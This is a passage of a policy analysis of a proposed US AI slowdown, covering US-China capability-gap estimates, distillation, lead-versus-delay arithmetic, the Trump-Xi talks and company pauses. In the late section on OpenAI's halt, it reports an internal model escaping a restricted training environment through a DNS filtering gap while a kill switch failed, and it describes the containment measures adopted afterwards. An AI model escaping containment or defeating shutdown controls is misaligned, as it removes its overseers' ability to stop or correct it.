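Verification gets harder the longer a pause lasts, because computing power keeps growing and a cheat could catch up with the leader faster. In Gan's example, catching up takes twelve months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors have to find violations sooner and sooner, which costs more. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs as much as the two countries gain by cooperating, and the agreement ends. It lasts 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible.

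All these dates come from invented payoffs, and Gan leaves out the risk of letting a rival's inspectors into sensitive sites, which some political scientists consider the main reason arms control is rare. The Pentagon would face that risk because it plans to train models on classified data. The dates are still useful as a rough guide to how long a pause could hold. Plan A's pause lasts five years, far longer than any of Gan's agreements hold. The "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted is within their range, if inspectors were in place when it began.

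## How large the US lead was and how much delay it allowed

The follower in Gan's example starts six months behind, which was also the usual estimate of how far China trailed the US when Stanley spoke. That same day, Volz and Metz (2026) wrote in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put the leading American models around six months ahead. Most measurements from 2026 fall between four and eight months, and the gap is often smaller in hacking than in general ability. A lead of that size allows a delay of a few months, but not of a year unless China slows down too.

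### How testers arrive at a number of months

Testers measure the US lead by finding the earliest American model that did about as well as a new Chinese model on a set of tasks, then counting the months between the two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models using an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached that score at the end of March, eight months earlier. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

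The result shows how long ago American companies were at the level Chinese companies have reached now. Chinese companies may need more or less time than that to reach today's American level.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 against the most capable publicly released American models and estimated that it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek claimed a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

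By June the Beijing company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had a stronger model, GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and level in cyber tasks with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On its scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so it succeeds about 91% of the time where the weaker model succeeds half the time.

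In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared models only on hacking. It put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Both of the open models it tested were Chinese. On 70 short tasks, one of them, GLM-5.2, matched American models released four months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

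On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. But according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results.

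A week after Kimi K3's launch, the British and American institutes published their own test of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The institutes did not estimate the US lead in months, but China had clearly not erased it in this field.

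The most recent measurements are of Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, as could Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has long wanted tighter controls on China, so an independent estimate is useful. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

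| Tester and date | Method | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Index of many benchmarks | Best Chinese and best US models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Set of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro and publicly released US models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Nine benchmarks, item response theory | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 (overall) and Opus 4.6 (cyber) | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
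| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | 4 to 7 months, cyber only |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Exploit building and a simulated network attack | Kimi K3 and the strongest US models | Large, no figure in months |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | Tests of exploit building | GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview | About 5 months, cyber only |
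| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 and closed models | 6 to 7 months, cyber only |

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint report that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The committees cited Anthropic's finding of a five-month gap. The one-month difference is smaller than the disagreement between testers, so it is weak evidence that the lead has shrunk. Their stronger point is that anyone can download GLM-5.3 and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, whereas Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

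A week later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on them.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates disagree partly because they count from different dates. The gap is smallest when a Chinese company releases a new model and then grows until the next release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported Barry's result on 23 October and counted back from that date to late March or April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so Barry and Anthropic may be describing nearly the same level of ability.

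The US lead over China usually looks much smaller when measured in per cent than in months. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7% in April. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

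The gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview in CAISI's scores depends heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. Good models now all score near the top of the older exams, so averaging over those exams makes the models look nearly equal. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring every model with one fixed set of benchmarks.

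Published tests have another weakness, because their questions can end up in a model's training data. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own unpublished test.

Even a lag measured in months can be misleading, because when the leader speeds up, a follower can be fewer months behind without being any closer in ability. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap of 8 points on its index. It also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the frontier moved unusually fast in early 2026.

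Testers also mostly compare models that the public can use. American companies hold back some of their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so the US lead is probably longer than these comparisons show. The Pentagon benefits from that extra lead only if companies give it early access to the unreleased models. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would make the gap look wider to outsiders than it really was.

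The gap can be narrower in practical use than on hard benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic makes its money from. Chinese models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, UK AISI paid about $85 for one full run of its network attack with Opus 4.5, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack, but an army that wants thousands of agents for routine work might still prefer it.

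In computing power, by contrast, the American lead is large. Volz and Metz call chips the one undeniable US advantage, and The Next Web puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Nobody can convert the lead in computing power into months, but it affects how many copies of a model a country can run and how quickly it can train the next one. A slowdown in training would use up some of the lead in models but would not necessarily reduce the lead in chips.

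### Chinese military use of AI

None of these figures measures what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has in service. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examined this in a 2026 report. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), the leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but high energy use and slow responses have kept them from wide deployment. The think tank puts Chinese models three to twelve months behind American ones.

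There are some public signs of specific projects. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. In 2025 it reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a self-driving support vehicle that used DeepSeek's models, and that PLA units had mentioned DeepSeek in purchasing notices. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, for helping to modernise China's military. The House committees' report has an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

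This is evidence that the PLA is interested in AI and is buying it, but not of how well the systems work, and the PLA has had no recent war in which to test them. American forces used AI to select targets in Iran, so on the public record the United States is ahead in deployment too. That record is limited because the PLA publishes much less than the Pentagon.

Chinese hackers have also shown that they do not need a frontier Chinese model. One state-sponsored group used Claude Code, an American product, for a spying campaign. In September and October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese attack tool running a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committees cite. Whoever the attackers were, they succeeded with a model some months behind the best.

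For most other military uses, the PLA still has to put the models it already has into service. If an American slowdown narrowed the gap between the best American and Chinese models, the PLA would benefit only as fast as it could adopt the newer Chinese ones.

### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A company that owns the stronger model can also copy the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. A rival normally gets only the finished text, so it learns less from each answer and needs many more of them.

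The method spares the rival much of the expert work and trial and error otherwise needed to find out what good answers look like, but the rival still needs the chips to train a large model.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Federal investigators had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of these developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day.

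Chinese developers' pace depends partly on that of American developers, because every American release gives Chinese developers something better to copy. If the releases stopped, Chinese developers would gradually run out of new material.

In Gan's calibration, China owes 81% of its progress to American models. GLM-5.3 is a reason to doubt that the share is so high. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so Zhipu could not easily have copied it, yet Zhipu had something comparable within about five months. Zhipu may have learned from GPT-5.5, a strong cyber model that OpenAI released to the public, or from Fable 5, which arrived in June. Some of the progress was presumably its own. Kimi K3, however, is evidence of greater reliance on American models. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain its poor performance on cyber exploits. American companies try to block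 their models from producing exploits, which would make those skills harder to copy than ordinary coding.

Rivals can only distil models they can access. If American companies trained more slowly but released each model immediately, Chinese developers would have less to copy only because there would be fewer new models. Training at full speed but holding models back for longer would also leave them less to copy, and it would increase the American lead in unreleased models.

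### The arithmetic of lead and delay

A simple formula, offered here as an illustration, connects the lead to the length of a slowdown:

lead after the slowdown = *L* − (*r* − *s*) × *d*

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both normally advance at the same pace. If the United States goes at half speed for six months while China carries on as before, the lead falls by (1 − 0.5) × 6 = 3 months, and three months remain. If China slows to 0.6 of the normal pace because it has less to copy, the lead falls by only (0.6 − 0.5) × 6 = 0.6 months, and 5.4 months remain.

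The most recent measured value of *L* is Epoch AI's six to seven months from October, with a midpoint of 6.5. It covers only cyber ability and compares open models with closed ones, but it is close to CAISI's six months for overall ability. The table also includes leads of four months (the low end of the 2026 measurements) and nine months (Ahmed's forecast).

| US slowdown | China's speed | Lead of 4 | Lead of 6.5 | Lead of 9 |
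|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed for 6 months | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Half speed for 6 months | 0.6 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Full halt for 6 months | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Full halt for 6 months | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Half speed for 24 months | 1 | −8 | −5.5 | −3 |
| Half speed for 24 months | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 6.6 |

A negative number means China has moved ahead. At the central estimate, American companies could go at half speed or even stop for six months and still be ahead at the end.

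The "extra year" that Amodei hoped for is much harder to fit within the US lead. The last two rows show a year's delay as 24 months at half speed, in which companies do 12 months' work. If China keeps its normal pace, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, so a year's delay would use up even a twelve-month lead, the top of the Center for a New American Security's range. By the same rule, the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November would shorten the lead by at most a month and a half. Stanley's phrase therefore fits a long slowdown that doesn't slow China much better than it fits a short one, though how much a lost month matters still depends on the payoffs in the worked example above.

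The value of 0.6 matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it. Gan's follower takes twelve months to close a six-month gap, which implies an average speed of 0.5, but that case is also invented. Tighter chip controls could lower China's speed, and Beijing could raise it by spending more if it saw an American slowdown as an opportunity. If China's speed were 1.2, the United States would lose 4.2 months of its lead by running at half speed for six months.

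### When the formula fails

The formula works only while both speeds stay constant, which is unlikely if AI helps build its successors. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested in the spring that the gap might already be widening because American companies were using AI to speed up their own development. In that case, a slowdown could take less away from the US lead. If AI had doubled the American pace from 1 to 2, for example, cutting it in half would return companies to 1, and a rival also moving at 1 would not gain on them.

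Automating AI research could also make a slowdown far more damaging to the country that slows. Suppose a country moves three times as fast once its models can do most AI research. If the United States reaches that point three months before China, then by the time China gets there, the US lead will have grown by another six months of progress at the earlier pace. If a long halt lets China reach it first, China gets that benefit instead. A country could reasonably slow down well before that point and still refuse to give up the last few months of its lead.

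If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, the lead in models would disappear overnight, however fast either country was advancing, and the formula would no longer hold. The formula also doesn't cover what happens after the slowdown ends. American companies that had kept buying chips during the slowdown could then train faster than before and regain some of the lead they had lost.

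## The Trump-Xi talks and the prospect of mutual restraint

The United States could delay AI development by a year or more and keep its lead only if China slowed down too, and neither Trump nor Xi is known to have proposed that in 2026. They discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Shenzhen meeting, the American side announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement limits how armed forces use AI, but not how fast companies in either country develop it.

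### The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons

The two countries had already agreed on one such limit. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human, not an AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security write in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that this took "a year of grinding diplomacy". Both governments included the commitment in their public accounts of the meeting, but they did not turn it into a treaty or set up a way to verify it. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing, since few leaders would want to leave that decision to a machine.

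A broader conversation about AI risk had gone badly earlier that year. According to Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, the Americans sent technical experts who set out the risks the two countries shared, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about US export controls on chips. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led US-China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council, so this is one side's account. But the complaint is consistent with other Chinese statements, since companies and officials there have often described the controls as the biggest constraint on their AI.

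China raised AI again when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. The leaders did not discuss it in depth, and by spring 2026 no talks had followed.

### Advice before the Beijing summit

Before Trump went to Beijing, Stokes and Remler urged him to focus on military AI. They wanted him to reaffirm the promise on nuclear weapons, have experts from both sides work out what it means in practice, and extend the talks to conventional weapons. They said officials should discuss cases such as an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target, or one country's autonomous drone ship colliding with the other's. Either could start a crisis if the victim mistook the accident for a deliberate attack. The July break-ins made the first example look much less hypothetical.

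Stokes and Remler wanted narrow talks because they thought the two governments had few other interests in common. Both want to avoid an accidental war, but their companies compete for the same markets, and they distrust each other over COVID-19 and surveillance. The two analysts expected critics to object that any agreement would constrain the United States more than China. They admitted that Beijing had a poor record, citing a 2015 cybersecurity deal, but answered that narrow talks would promote responsible behaviour without constraining American capabilities. That is a reasonable defence of rules for drone ships, but it can't be used to defend a slowdown, which constrains capabilities by design.

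McGuire doubted that China would negotiate on AI safety in good faith. In his view, Beijing worried less about terrorists getting dangerous models than about falling further behind the United States, and it saw talks mainly as a way to get American technology. He thought it would refuse any limit that kept it from catching up, and would probably break such a limit if it did agree to one.

He therefore recommended "maximum pressure" alongside a dialogue confined to safety. Washington would stop China from buying American AI chips, smuggling them through other countries, renting them through the cloud or making its own with American tools. McGuire estimated that this could stretch the US lead from eight months to 18 or 24 months. If China were that far behind and afraid of what American AI might do to it, it would have a reason to accept limits on both countries and keep to them.

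An 18-month lead would also allow the year's delay that Amodei wanted and still leave the United States six months ahead. McGuire's policy could make an American slowdown easier, although he wants to extend the lead rather than use it up. But the policy would deliberately put China in the position in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a country to turn to sabotage.

McGuire rejected waiting for a disaster to change minds in Beijing. He wrote that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the two countries agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban the following year. China has had no comparable experience.

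The history of nuclear testing is a little more encouraging. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty, and the pause held for almost three years. But it ended in the way the Pentagon would fear, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a large series of explosions it had prepared in secret. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

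### Beijing, May 2026

Trump followed neither piece of advice closely. Before the summit, most observers expected AI and chips to be a priority, and Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the American delegation at the last minute. But the leaders made little visible progress, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. Trump's remarks to reporters on the flight home suggested that the two sides had discussed little about AI beyond cooperation on safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not discussed chip export controls.

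After the summit, China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date. The United States had made no similar announcement when CSIS published its analysis a week later. The summit produced no agreement on military AI or the pace of AI development.

Trump was more forthcoming about hacking. He said he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi and that Xi had brought up American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too," Trump told reporters. He gave no sign of wanting either country to hold back.

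### China's answer to the calls for a slowdown

China's foreign ministry gave its view of a slowdown on Monday 14 September, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for one. Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called instead for "open and inclusive development".

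The next day, when a reporter asked about the American calls and how China assessed the risks, Guo gave a longer and milder answer. He said AI was developing at "incredible speed", which made it more important to adjust regulation and "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he also pointed to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Chinese authorities had released it on the day of his first remark, with an updated classification of risks and recommendations for countering them.

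Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown in his two answers. China's stated position is that development and security deserve equal emphasis and that all countries should write the rules together. He did not offer to limit China's pace or ask the United States to limit its own.

Guo's answers fit poorly with Dodge and Hochberg's theory that Beijing wants everyone to slow down. If they were right, Chinese officials would probably have welcomed the news that the leading American companies wanted a slower pace, but Guo complained about fear-mongering. He may have been wary because Anthropic also wanted to hold China back, or because Chinese officials doubted that the companies would slow down. But nothing he said suggests that Beijing was trying to talk the United States into a slowdown.

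### Xi's visit to Washington, 23 to 25 September

Xi began his state visit to Washington on 23 September, the day of Stanley's remark, and held talks with Trump at the White House the next morning, as planned.

The day before the visit, Hyams (2026) wrote in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* that Trump and Xi would discuss AI policy alongside the heads of the biggest AI companies. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed who sits on the board of a political group that supports AI rules, wanted the two countries to treat safety as a shared priority.

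*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts thought it improbable that Trump and Xi would agree to slow AI, and that neither leader seemed interested. The Atlantic Council gave the same warning on 14 September but added, "Don't count them out either." That hedge was sensible because, although the two governments had done very little about AI together, the July break-ins had given them a new reason to talk, and they had several more meetings ahead.

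Officials had prepared the AI part of the visit during trade negotiations in the United States a few days earlier. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the countries' trade consultations. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents, and that the American side proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

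Putting AI safety into trade talks went against McGuire's advice. He had wanted any dialogue to exclude export controls, because he expected Beijing to use it to get them loosened. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said in the White House talks that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" in AI. He did not mention chips there, but a government that wanted the controls lifted might well use such words. He also said that humans must keep AI under their control, and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse.

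By 26 September both governments had published the results of the talks, the United States in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. AI was seventh of the eight items on China's list. Xinhua added that the two countries' armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

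The lists differ in one respect. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The discrepancy between the lists is trivial in itself, but it shows that an American announcement of what both leaders accepted may not match China's account.

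The summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw some value in working groups that could stop disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The incident channel could help if, for example, an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident, though this would help only if Beijing believed it. However, the White House did not define an incident, and a channel for reporting accidents does not oblige anyone to train models more slowly.

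Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was already setting limits on the dialogue. He wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". China wants the United Nations to take the leading role, so the two governments would disagree about where to negotiate a slowdown even if they both wanted one. This obstacle may be smaller than it looks, because Beijing had just accepted a dialogue between the two countries alone. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports its approval.

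Trump and Xi also talked about the danger of AI differently. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a news story on the summit, reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi took a more measured tone. Xi's remarks did not commit him to anything, but they left him freer to accept a limit later.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

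Bessent described the agreement on military AI to CNBC the following day, after returning from China, and counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip. According to Lawder and Chiacu, he said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes".

Later in the interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying both sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Rules based on this version could allow a commander to order an attack by a swarm of drones and let the drones choose all the targets, whereas the broader version would require a person to take part whenever an AI system chose a target.

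China's account does not settle which version is right. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions, and the only agreement it reports from the meeting is to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole. Xi's general principle could cover Bessent's more specific one, but does not confirm it.

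Other reports add little. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, a phrase that does not appear in Xinhua's account. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

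No text of the agreement has become public, and no report mentions inspections or a penalty for breaking it. The main evidence that it exists is Bessent's description of it on television. The 2024 understanding had no means of enforcement either, but both governments published the same commitment.

It is also unclear whether the round of AI dialogue that both governments had announced for November took place. The Korea Times had interpreted that announcement as referring to the Shenzhen meeting itself. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

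### How much the November agreement would restrict

Even the broad version might change little about how American forces fight. When Central Command used Claude to help pick targets in Iran, people could take part in every decision simply by approving it. The agreement would not limit how quickly or carefully they did so. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, a standard that leaves similar discretion.

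McGuire predicted in the spring that nuclear weapons were probably "a class of one", because Washington and Beijing would not willingly give up the advantages of using AI in any other military capability. The principle they seem to have accepted in November covers every kind of weapon, but it does not really refute his prediction, because a country can put AI into all of its weapons and still keep a person involved.

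The agreement seems at odds with the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic. In February, Hegseth refused to give the company assurances about fully autonomous weapons, and by Bessent's account Trump gave Xi something similar nine months later. The two decisions can be reconciled, because the Pentagon objected to letting a supplier set the limits, and a president may accept limits that he would not accept from a company. Still, the agreement suggests that some of what Anthropic asked for was acceptable in itself.

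### Why it does not answer Stanley

The November agreement concerns the use of AI in military decisions. Both countries can comply with it while training the most powerful models they can build, so it is not the slowdown Stanley rejected. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American companies must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official could agree with Stanley about the pace of development and with Trump and Xi about human involvement in military decisions.

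If Bessent described it correctly, the agreement is evidence against the broader claim that Beijing will accept no limit on military AI. But it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept a slowdown, which would require China to give up much more. Commanders generally want to control their own weapons, so a rule requiring them to do so is easy to accept.

The terms of a slowdown would also affect who ends up ahead. Suppose China is six months behind. If both countries stop for a year, China will still be six months behind, and McGuire thinks it would refuse that. If they agree to cap AI at the level American models have already reached, China can catch up in about six months at its normal pace, which the Pentagon would be very unlikely to accept. A deal would need terms somewhere between the two, perhaps with concessions on chips or trade to make up the difference. Amodei left those terms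 for governments to work out.

None of the published accounts of the three meetings mentions an American request for a joint slowdown or a Chinese refusal of one. If American companies had slowed down together that autumn, they would have done so without any promise from China, so "unilateral" would have been accurate. But only the US government could have asked for such a promise, and there is no public sign that it did.

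## What was slowed, and what was not, after the remarks

OpenAI, one of the Pentagon's suppliers, halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, three days before Stanley spoke, and resumed on 1 October. Two months later Anthropic delayed a training run. Both companies acted without any promise from China, so these steps come closer to the unilateral slowdown Stanley rejected than anything in the talks with Xi. The Trump administration did not limit the pace of development.

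### OpenAI's halt, 20 September to 1 October

OpenAI paused training because a model had escaped again. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. The model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI's kill switch also failed.

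This was the company's second pause in five weeks. On 18 August it had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes that first pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's own safety policy. Axios described the August measure more narrowly, as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ten days after announcing the pause, OpenAI began training its next, more powerful model, so a company can evidently pause one kind of training while starting a bigger project in another.

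The September halt went further, but it did not affect the products OpenAI already sold. According to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the company launched several new products, including a personal assistant, at its developer conference on 29 September, while the halt was still in force. Pentagon staff who used ChatGPT through GenAI.mil presumably noticed no change. It is not clear whether Stanley knew about the halt when he spoke.

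Stanley would have had trouble objecting to OpenAI's halt, because the armed forces stop using their own equipment when it proves unsafe, without waiting for China to do the same. In December 2023 the US military grounded its whole fleet of V-22 Ospreys for three months after a crash off Japan killed eight airmen. That took working aircraft away from units that needed them, whereas OpenAI paused development for eleven days on models that nobody outside the company was using yet.

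The rules OpenAI wrote afterwards may take more time than the halt, because the halt happened once and the rules require reviews of every new frontier model. On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet. A separate mechanism can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, which addresses the failed kill switch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that a model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next, and that the stricter requirements are slowing releases.

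### The White House accord of 29 September

While OpenAI's training was still stopped, Trump brought the leaders of the AI industry to the White House to sign a two-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk signed it, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

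1. The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and ensures that the model does not hack into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
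4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

None of the four controls limits how large a model a company may train or how soon it may start the next one. That is why Zuckerberg, who had argued for building faster, could sign the same accord as Amodei. The controls might still slow a company indirectly, since a problem that an auditor finds takes time to fix. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

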